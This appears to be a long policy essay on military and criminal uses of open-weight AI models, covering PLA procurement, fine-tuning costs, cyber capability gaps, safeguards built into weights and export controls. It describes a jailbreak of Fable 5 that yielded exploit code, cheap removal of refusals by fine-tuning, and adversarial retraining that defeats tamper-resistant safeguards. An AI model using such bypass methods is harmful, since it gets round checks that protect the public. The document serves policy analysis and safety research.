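The PLA wanted AI for this kind of work before it had good Chinese models. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, which sought AI for command, intelligence, targeting and other uses. After DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, the PLA no longer needed Meta for a capable base model.

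Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, unveiled a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek in February 2025. It could reportedly carry out support tasks on its own at 50 kilometers an hour. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records for an investigation that TechCentral republished in October. A dozen of the 2025 PLA tenders it reviewed indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and one referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Beihang University, known for military aviation research, had filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to attack other drones and light aircraft.

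According to the Reuters investigation, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system using DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison also seems odd, because planners working at that rate would have only about 17 seconds for each scenario, too little time for real planning.

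Procurement notices are more useful, because they state what a particular unit wanted to buy. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe several from 2025:

- A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks and defense, that would work with DeepSeek and other large models. The required functions included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
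- Another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, extracting information, drafting documents, analyzing flight paths and comparing images.
- Other requests covered command of groups of unmanned vehicles, and propaganda.
- A research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to use with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B in modeling electromagnetic and infrared signatures.

The laboratory's DeepSeek-70B is most likely built on an American model. The 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released with R1 was Meta's Llama, fine-tuned on R1's answers. If the laboratory meant that model, a PLA unit was still building on Meta's pretraining after China had strong models of its own, and it may not have realized this.

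The requests continued in 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes the records in a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In January the PLA sought servers for a command information system that would support both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it wanted models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to run on an internal network disconnected from the internet, to help write software and build AI agents. A notice from July concerned hospital records.

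When a model runs on an isolated network, its developer can't see what users ask, refuse them service or switch the model off. An army could contract with a cooperative company for the same arrangement, but open weights let it run a model this way without the developer's consent.

In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts. These documents are a small share of PLA purchasing, since the PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, but the most sensitive projects presumably don't appear there.

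Cheung and Lau also found PLA specialists who had doubts. Experts at an artillery academy thought R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles and that the "more compact" V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, so the experts either meant a reduced version or had not looked closely. Defense research institutes reported varying response times, results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and tests with too few samples.

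All this is good evidence that the PLA wants open-weight models and is trying them out, but much weaker evidence that it relies on them in operations. A procurement notice describes a purchase that may never happen, and a patent doesn't require a working product. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Commercial AI can also reach an army without published weights. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

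### The cost of adapting a published model

Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, makes a convenient example because the company's technical report gives the necessary figures. K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for any one token, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Suppose an army then fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens. The formula from earlier, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives:

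Pretraining: 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.55 × 10¹³ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Fine-tuning: 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15.5 trillion | 100 million |
| Time on one H100, by arithmetic alone | 2.1 million hours | 13 hours |
| Rent at $2 an hour | $4.1 million | $27 |

The parameter count is the same in both lines, so the ratio is 100 million to 15.5 trillion, or about 0.00065%. By this measure, the downloaded model has already had 99.999% of its training, while uranium enriched to 60% has had 98% of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

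Nobody could do the job on one H100 for $27. At one byte per parameter, K2 takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so storing the model takes 13 chips. H100s usually come in machines of eight, so the practical minimum for running it is 16. Fine-tuning all the weights needs several times as much memory, but engineers can avoid most of the increase by training a small set of added weights. The number of chips the army needs depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the amount of fine-tuning.

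The ratio also leaves out most of the human work. If officers spent ten minutes writing or checking each of 100,000 records, they would need almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. Even at modest salaries, that costs thousands of times as much as the computing. The work also requires someone who can fine-tune a model without damaging what it already does well. Failed attempts matter less, because a hundred failures at this rate would add only $2,700 in computer rental. Testing can cost far more than everything else combined, particularly if it involves ships or aircraft.

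The extra training may not help very much, either. A hundred million tokens can teach a model an army's vocabulary, its report formats and a good deal of doctrine, but they are unlikely to make it much better at reasoning. Reinforcement learning can do that, but it takes more compute. So the ratio shows how little of the original training an army has to repeat, not how close the army is to a useful weapon.

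### What an army still needs

An army that has downloaded a model still lacks several things. The judgments in this table are rough and differ a lot between a great power and everyone else.

| Input | For China's army | For a small army | Can outsiders withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips to run the model | Plentiful | Affordable, if someone will sell them | Partly |
| Classified data | It makes its own | Scarce | Hardly |
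| Sensors and weapons platforms | Plentiful | Scarce, apart from small drones | Partly, as with other arms |
| Integration | Many contractors | Scarce | Hardly |
| Realistic testing | Scarce | Scarce, unless it is at war | No |

Export controls target chips, so it helps to estimate how many an army would need. If 100,000 officers and clerks each used 100,000 tokens a day from a model the size of K2, they would use 10 billion tokens a day in total. At two operations per active parameter for each token, that would take 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, or about 19 H100s at the rate assumed so far. Chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training models. At a tenth of the assumed rate, the army would need about 190 H100s, which would cost around $6 million and have about a quarter of one percent of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site.

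China already has enough chips for the office and intelligence work in most of the notices. An Nvidia spokesman told Reuters the same, although Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so. Intensive uses, such as running models over continuous video from thousands of drones, would need more chips. Military-linked academics still prefer Nvidia's products. In two years of their patent applications, Reuters counted 35 that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend line. An officer who runs a research center at a PLA university said that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

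McFaul and Bresnick nonetheless argue for strict chip controls. They reason that Chinese companies, not the PLA, train the models the PLA uses, so slowing the companies also slows the military. The argument is sound for future models, but not for K2 or any other model already on the PLA's servers.

Classified data is scarce in the sense that nobody sells it. A model that identifies enemy radars needs recordings of those radars, and one that drafts intelligence reports needs good reports to imitate. Big armies produce such data every day, and outsiders can't stop them from using it, but a small army or an armed group may have very little. ChatBIT's dataset of only 100,000 records may indicate that even PLA researchers can't easily collect suitable material, since secrecy rules also keep one part of an army from sharing data with another.

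Sensors and platforms are the satellites, radars, drones, vehicles and missiles that a model would take data from or direct. Of the inputs on this list, they are the most like fissile material, because they are physical and states already control exports of many of them. The comparison is limited, though, because small drones are consumer goods and a model used to plan supply convoys or break into computers needs no special platform.

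Integration means connecting the model to those systems so that it gets the right data in time and its answers reach someone who can act on them. The work is slow and requires people who understand both the software and the equipment. China has many companies competing to do it. Libya struggled with centrifuges partly because its institutions couldn't manage a complicated project, and a badly run army would probably struggle with integration for the same reason.

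Testing is probably the hardest of these to get, even for China. An assistant that summarizes documents can make mistakes and still save time, but a system that helps choose targets has to work while the enemy is jamming its radio links and trying to deceive it. Exercises only partly reproduce those conditions. An army at war can test constantly, whatever its size, but China has not fought a large war since 1979. Chinese researchers' complaints about small samples and unreproducible results suggest that the PLA hasn't solved this problem.

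Outsiders could not base a control regime on most of this list, because an army produces its own data and does its integration and testing at home. In building a nuclear weapon, getting the fissile material is the hard part and the rest is comparatively easy. Military AI is closer to the reverse once someone has published a model's weights, because an army can get the most expensive component for free and still spend years on the others.

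### How far open models trail

Controls on closed models can still delay an army or a criminal, as long as open models are worse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, puts the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest could be done by a technically minded novice, and the hardest need a decade of experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

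Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, in June 2026. On the separate tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier in November 2025. UK AISI trusts the network comparison less because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks are also easier to attack than real ones, since nobody defends them and an attacker's mistakes set off no alarms.

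Other estimates are similar. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 in hacking, but in overall ability it matched GLM-5.2 with a model from December 2025, six months older. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the general gap at four to eight months.

Open models were also cheaper. One attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

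The lag between closed and open models determines how much time controls give defenders, because most of the tools for control belong to the company that runs the model. The company can check who its customers are, monitor what they do and cut them off, but these tools stop working for a given ability once somebody publishes a model that has it. If a closed model acquires the ability in January and an open one matches it in June, defenders have five months to fix the weaknesses it would let attackers exploit. A company can give defenders more time by letting them use the model before it sells it to anyone else.

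In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete software exploits by itself. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). UK AISI had recorded a large jump in ability with Mythos Preview and warned that its estimate of open models' lag didn't predict whether they would repeat the jump.

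*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", a cyberattack test, in July, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so on about 20.

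GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai announced it on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, found it similar to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. By that comparison, the lag was still only about five months, even after one of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found it could complete 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result yet for an open model but behind the leading closed models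 of the time.

Attackers can use such abilities quickly. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within a few days in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

A five-month lag matters much less for conventional military uses. If an army needs two years to connect a model to its command system and test it, waiting for the open version extends the process from 24 months to 29. The army can also start with an older model and swap in the newer one when it appears. Delay is much more useful against hacking than against military planning, because hackers can often use a model on the day it comes out, and defenders usually have specific flaws to repair in the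 meantime.

The lag also depends on companies' decisions. It would vanish if a leading developer published its best weights, and grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs or had to train with fewer chips.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

A developer can't recall a published model but might still build protection into its weights. The 1946 board hoped for something similar when it considered denatured uranium fuel. The protection has to be in the weights because monitoring and account checks run only on the developer's servers. Developers normally train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove those refusals cheaply.

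A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens, and removed documents about biological threats from some of the training sets. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a small classifier then assessed them. The filtering increased compute by less than 1%.

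The filtered models did much worse on the removed subject and about as well as the others on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier methods that tried to remove the knowledge after the model had learned it.

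This is a real improvement, but 300 million tokens requires little computing. For a model of this size, one H100 can process them in less than nine hours, for about $17 at the usual rental price. The protection comes from the difficulty of finding and preparing that much text on a subject few people write about, and of knowing which of it is correct. A government laboratory might manage that where an amateur could not.

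The authors also acknowledged a limitation of the filtered models. A model that had never learned the dangerous facts could still use them when they appeared in its prompt, for example because a search tool had found them.

Other researchers have tried to make models hard to retrain. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks during training so that the model learned to withstand them, and reported that the protection survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues retested this and similar defenses and found that small changes to the test defeated them. They concluded that such protections are very easy to overrate. This is a reason for caution about any new defense, since its inventors are usually the first to test it.

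Shilov, Cloud and colleagues proposed an alternative to filtering in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Their method steers what a model learns about one subject into a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes before release. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with an older unlearning method. The older method is quite easy to undo, so seven times as many steps may still not be many. The technique's main advantage is that it works better than filtering when some documents are mislabeled, as some always will be in a training set of trillions of tokens.

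### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing a model, a developer can also try to find out how dangerous it would become in hostile hands. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained the model to be as harmful as they could make it.

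OpenAI trained gpt-oss for biology using reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. For hacking, the company trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not advance the state of the art by much. OpenAI based its decision to release the model partly on these findings.

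The design suits open weights much better than measuring how often the model refuses, because it assumes the refusals will be gone. OpenAI also has more skill and computing power than almost any attacker. But the test covers only what OpenAI's staff could achieve in the summer of 2025, and the weights will still be available when people know better ways to train them.

Comparing a new model with those already published also lets the accepted level of risk rise with each release. If each model may be 5% more dangerous than the last, after ten releases the increase can reach 63%, though no single developer has done anything that looks reckless. Comparing models with a fixed level of risk avoids this, as long as the developer doesn't move the level.

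### Narrow knowledge and general abilities

Filtering works in *Deep Ignorance* because knowledge of biological threats makes up a small and recognizable part of the training data. A classifier can find most of those documents, and a model trained without them still learns to write, program and do ordinary biology. The facts are also specific results of decades of laboratory work, which a model can't work out from general principles, so it lacks them until someone supplies them.

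Planning has no such set of documents. A model learns to plan from software projects, business plans, histories, recipes, chess commentary and millions of other texts in which someone arranges steps towards a goal. A developer who removed all of these would have little left to train on. Removing only military writing would produce a model that still plans well but lacks military terms, which an army can teach it with its own manuals.

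The same goes for image analysis. To find tanks in a satellite photograph, a model has to recognize edges, shadows and shapes at different scales, as it does to count cars in a parking lot or find storm damage. A developer could remove every picture of a tank from the training data, but an army has plenty of its own. Once a model can recognize these features, a few thousand labeled examples may be enough to teach it a new kind of vehicle.

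Hacking lies between these cases. Some of it depends on specific facts and tricks, which a filter could catch. Much of the rest is the ability to read code closely and notice what its author overlooked, which a model also needs to program well. A filter strict enough to prevent hacking would probably ruin the model for programmers, its largest group of paying customers.

Most of the military uses in the Chinese notices are general-purpose. The unit that wanted DeepSeek for translation, summaries, document drafting and image comparison asked almost entirely for things an insurance company would also buy.

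## Legal controls on models that already exist

If developers can't filter planning or image analysis out of a model, governments that worry about those abilities have to regulate who may receive, use or change the trained model. The United States, the European Union and China have all tried this since the start of 2025. The American and Chinese export rules both leave a gap by exempting weights that anyone can already download.

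### Licenses for closed weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control exports of the most advanced models' weights. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) dealt mainly with chips, but it also covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Companies would have needed a license to send these weights to most countries. The law firm Steptoe notes that these would have been the first American export controls on model weights.

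The department based its control over models trained abroad on the chips used to train them. If someone trained a model above the threshold in a foreign data center, using advanced chips subject to American export law, the model's weights fell under that law too, and so did fine-tuned copies.

In one respect the rule treated weights like fissile material, as a stock to guard. Foreign data centers with a special approved status would have had to keep the weights on dedicated machines, vet their staff and limit how fast data could leave. Any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months could have offered only a narrow interface, such as one for sending the model questions. For a 1,000-gigabyte model, that speed is about 63 kilobytes a second, slower than almost any home internet connection. The same data centers could have fine-tuned a controlled model using up to 25% of the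 original training operations. For a model at the control threshold, that is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight times what Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2.

Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that published weights were exempt. A company would have needed a license to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them online for anyone to download, including China's army. The exemption probably did little to weaken the controls at the time, since the best-known open models were well below the threshold. Politics also helps explain the exemption. An essay in Just Security cites the intense backlash against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, as an example of what regulating open models could provoke.

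Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, so the controls on weights were never tested in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier.

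### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Thirteen months later, the same administration imposed a much broader control on two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9, 2026. Both are built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organizations for defensive security work.

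On June 12, a letter from the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied both inside the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

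Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and get it to identify flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government and Anthropic disagree about how much this mattered. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports the government's account as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

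Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor. Every other model the company tried could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which no American official could switch off. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others could check it, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The government would have had a stronger case if the bypass had unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking ability, but nothing public shows that it did.

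The shutdown lasted 18 days. On June 26 the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick warnings about serious bypasses. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Both models returned the next day, but Mythos 5 was available only to a set of American organizations.

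Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Apparently it didn't have to, since Fable 5 became available worldwide again. In effect, the government used an export rule to make Anthropic fix a product. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames this on the lack of a standard American process for judging a model's risks and choosing a proportionate remedy.

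Anthropic's servers were a very effective chokepoint, and the company cut off access worldwide within hours. The R Street Institute therefore goes too far in concluding that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, on the grounds that officials track goods by serial number. But the control couldn't separate permitted users from prohibited ones, and it left similar models on sale. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, objects that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout. According to a Lawfare essay, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as available across borders.

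### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department often notifies a company by private letter that a particular sale needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters usually concern chips or chipmaking equipment for particular Chinese buyers. The June letter covered every foreigner. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it a strange basis for a restriction that also applies to Canadians. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

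Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been controlling:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to fix the problem.
- **The answers.** Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the letter named the models, not particular answers, and didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.
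- **Access to the running model.** This is what the letter restricted, and it has the weakest legal support.

American law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a user who sends Fable a question sees only an answer, not the weights or code. The Commerce Department issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department had none.

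The government's best argument is probably that access gives away part of the technology if a foreign company can train its own model on Fable's answers, which is called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to software. Giving a foreign national source code, which programmers read and write, can count as an export. Giving the same person object code, which computers run, does not, although engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is legally sound but understates the practical problem, because distillation doesn't have to be laborious. That is a good reason for Congress to write a rule on access, but not for reading one into the existing law.

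Legion LegalTech, a company that employs developers in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports the company's argument that no existing export category covers access to a model in the cloud. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to rule on it in this case.

### China's draft of October 2026

China's commerce ministry took the opposite approach to access in draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, published on October 16, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need a license to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas, but foreigners could keep using it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt.

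The draft followed months of hints. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. In August, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that he thought the government had not decided how to balance openness against security. Openness has spread Chinese technology around the world, and it suits companies that are short of chips because users can run a published model on their own hardware. Webster thought it entirely possible that cyber threats to Chinese interests would eventually push officials towards control, though this evidently hadn't happened yet. He doubted that fear of dissidents with open models would do so, because officials already watch the Chinese internet so closely.

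The most important clause may be the one that would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Even a simplified license would let officials stop a release before it happened. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A Chinese licensing office could therefore affect the world's supply of open models more than any American one. But it could do nothing about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, so it may not intend to refuse many licenses.

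### The European threshold for modified models

The European Union regulates changes to a model as well as its first release. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The duties cover only the modification. They include technical documentation, a summary of the training data and, for the most powerful models, a risk assessment.

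Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the one-third threshold. The table compares that threshold with several changes described earlier and with the American limit for approved data centers.

| Change or limit | Share of original training compute |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Kimi K2 on 100 million tokens | 0.00065% |
| ChatBIT's military fine-tuning | About 0.005% |
| Retraining a filtered model on biological threats, as in *Deep Ignorance* | 0.05% |
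| Distillation from 23 million answers | 0.8% |
| American limit for approved data centers (withdrawn) | 25% |
| EU threshold | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale estimated for Grok 4 | Almost 100% |

To reach the threshold with Kimi K2, a company would have to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. That is 52,000 times as many as in the fine-tuning example, and renting the chips would cost about $1.4 million instead of $27.

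The threshold is a sensible way to decide who has to document a model, because a small business that adapts one to answer customers' emails shouldn't have to do the same paperwork as the original developer. But the threshold can't be used to identify danger, since the military and biological examples in the table fall far below it. Only a company doing something close to a second pretraining run, or very large-scale reinforcement learning, would exceed it.

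The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not limit how heavily a European army could retrain a model. The company that published the original model for general use would still have its own duties. States' legal reviews of new weapons apply at the point of use, because reviewers decide whether an army could lawfully use a particular weapon, whatever model it contains.

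### What export law can reach after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if they are applied only at the right chokepoints. The published file is no longer a chokepoint, so the candidates are what people still need to use it and whatever they make from it and keep private.

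Computing power is the most obvious thing to control once a model exists. When the Commerce Department dropped the 2025 rule, it also warned companies about letting American chips train or run Chinese models. A control on running a model can reach data centers that serve millions of people, but it does much less against a small group with one rented machine or an army that needs only a couple of hundred chips for office work.

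Governments can also restrict dealings with a named user. If the United States puts a Chinese laboratory on its trade blacklist, American suppliers need a license to send it controlled goods, even if the laboratory already has every open model. This is an end-use control like those the chemical weapons treaty relies on, and it works only if officials know who the buyer is.

A third possibility is a private adaptation of a public model. If a contractor fine-tunes an open model on classified radar recordings and keeps the new weights secret, export law can in principle cover those weights as it covers other unpublished technology. This could stop an American contractor from selling the adapted model to a foreign army, but it has no effect on an army that adapts the public model itself.

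Export law is therefore most effective before publication, when one company still holds the weights. Controlling them then would mean requiring a license to publish, which American export law has generally avoided.

### Should governments ban open release?

In the United States, requiring a license to publish model weights would raise the question of whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the answer is unclear and wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections either way.

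The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to defend on that ground, since nobody can learn a developer's ideas by reading a trillion numbers. But researchers do publish weights so that colleagues can study them.

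Courts have long distrusted laws that require people to get permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court let a state license films only if the censor decided quickly, had to prove that a refusal was justified, and faced prompt review by a judge. The June letter to Anthropic would have failed any such test because it came without detailed reasons, a hearing or a deadline for a decision.

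Opponents of a ban also doubt that anyone could enforce it. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says people share published weights worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. The article replies that people say the same about gun control, and that governments have restricted guns with good results. This reply is partly right, since an imperfect ban can still keep a model out of banks, hospitals and app stores. But the comparison with guns is limited, because every gun has to be manufactured, while copying a model costs almost nothing.

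The history of software controls is discouraging too. Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on digital goods have done far worse than controls on physical ones. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and in 1996 it moved most commercial encryption to lighter controls. Controls on unpublished AI weights have a better chance than the encryption rules had, because a good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but someone who reads a paper about a leading model still needs a fortune in chips to train one. Controls on published weights have much the same problem as the encryption rules.

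A ban would also affect countries that had no say in it. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to run its essential technology on its own terms. The Fable shutdown gave foreign governments a practical reason to care, because one letter from Washington removed a service people were using around the world. Two days later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The city can't have built the model in response, but nobody can withdraw the weights it already has.

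Open weights don't guarantee independence, however. An essay in Lawfare compares them with the subsidized Chinese equipment that Ethiopia used for its telephone network. Ethiopia got service quickly, then needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is somewhat unfair because open models keep working without their developer. But a country that builds its public services around one company's models will still depend on that company for the next version, and probably on foreign chips.

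Supporters of open release make several other arguments. Outsiders can examine published weights directly, while users of a closed model see only what the company chooses to show them. Some research on safeguards that resist retraining depends on access to model weights. Most governments and universities can't afford to train a leading model, and poorer ones may not be able to pay for access either. With open weights, they can adapt a model to a local language or use it on medical records they don't want to send abroad.

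Another benefit of open models is that companies charging for closed ones have to compete with cheap alternatives that customers can run themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics wants a mix of open and closed models, partly so that defensive AI tools spread widely. It disputes the view of Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, that open weights discourage investment in better models. Ball's worry is reasonable, since a company may hesitate to spend billions on something a rival will give away six months later. But spending on closed models has grown enormously while open models followed close behind, so any such effect has been hard to see.

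The benefits are strongest for models that add little danger, as most do. They are weaker for the first open model that can reliably help an amateur with a biological weapon, because its release can't be undone. A rule for the few models that dangerous would do less harm than a general ban. The Just Security essay similarly proposes deciding how to release each model based on its risk, instead of trying to keep public information from particular people.

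### Evidence before and after release

After a model is released, regulators can see how people use it instead of having to predict this, but they have fewer ways to stop what they see.

| Rule | When it acts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| American license for closed weights (withdrawn) | Before publication | Training compute, where the weights are, and who can copy them |
| June 2026 order | After launch, while the company held the weights | What a bypass adds to existing tools, and who the users are |
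| China's draft licenses | Before a new model goes abroad | What the model can do, and whether it is already public |
| EU duties on the first developer | Mostly before release | Training compute and tests of risk |
| EU duties on modifiers | After the original release | Compute used for the original and for the change |

To justify blocking a model's publication, a regulator would need test results from people who had removed its safeguards and seriously tried to make it dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The regulator would also have to compare those results with results from models that people can already download. If an equally capable open model is likely within months, the regulator should be able to name what defenders will do with the delay.

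American policy currently prioritizes the wrong models for review, because a company can repair a closed model after a mistake, as Anthropic did with Fable, but can't recall an open one. The White House finished a voluntary review process for advanced models in August 2026, but the process reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models, which is an understandable aim.

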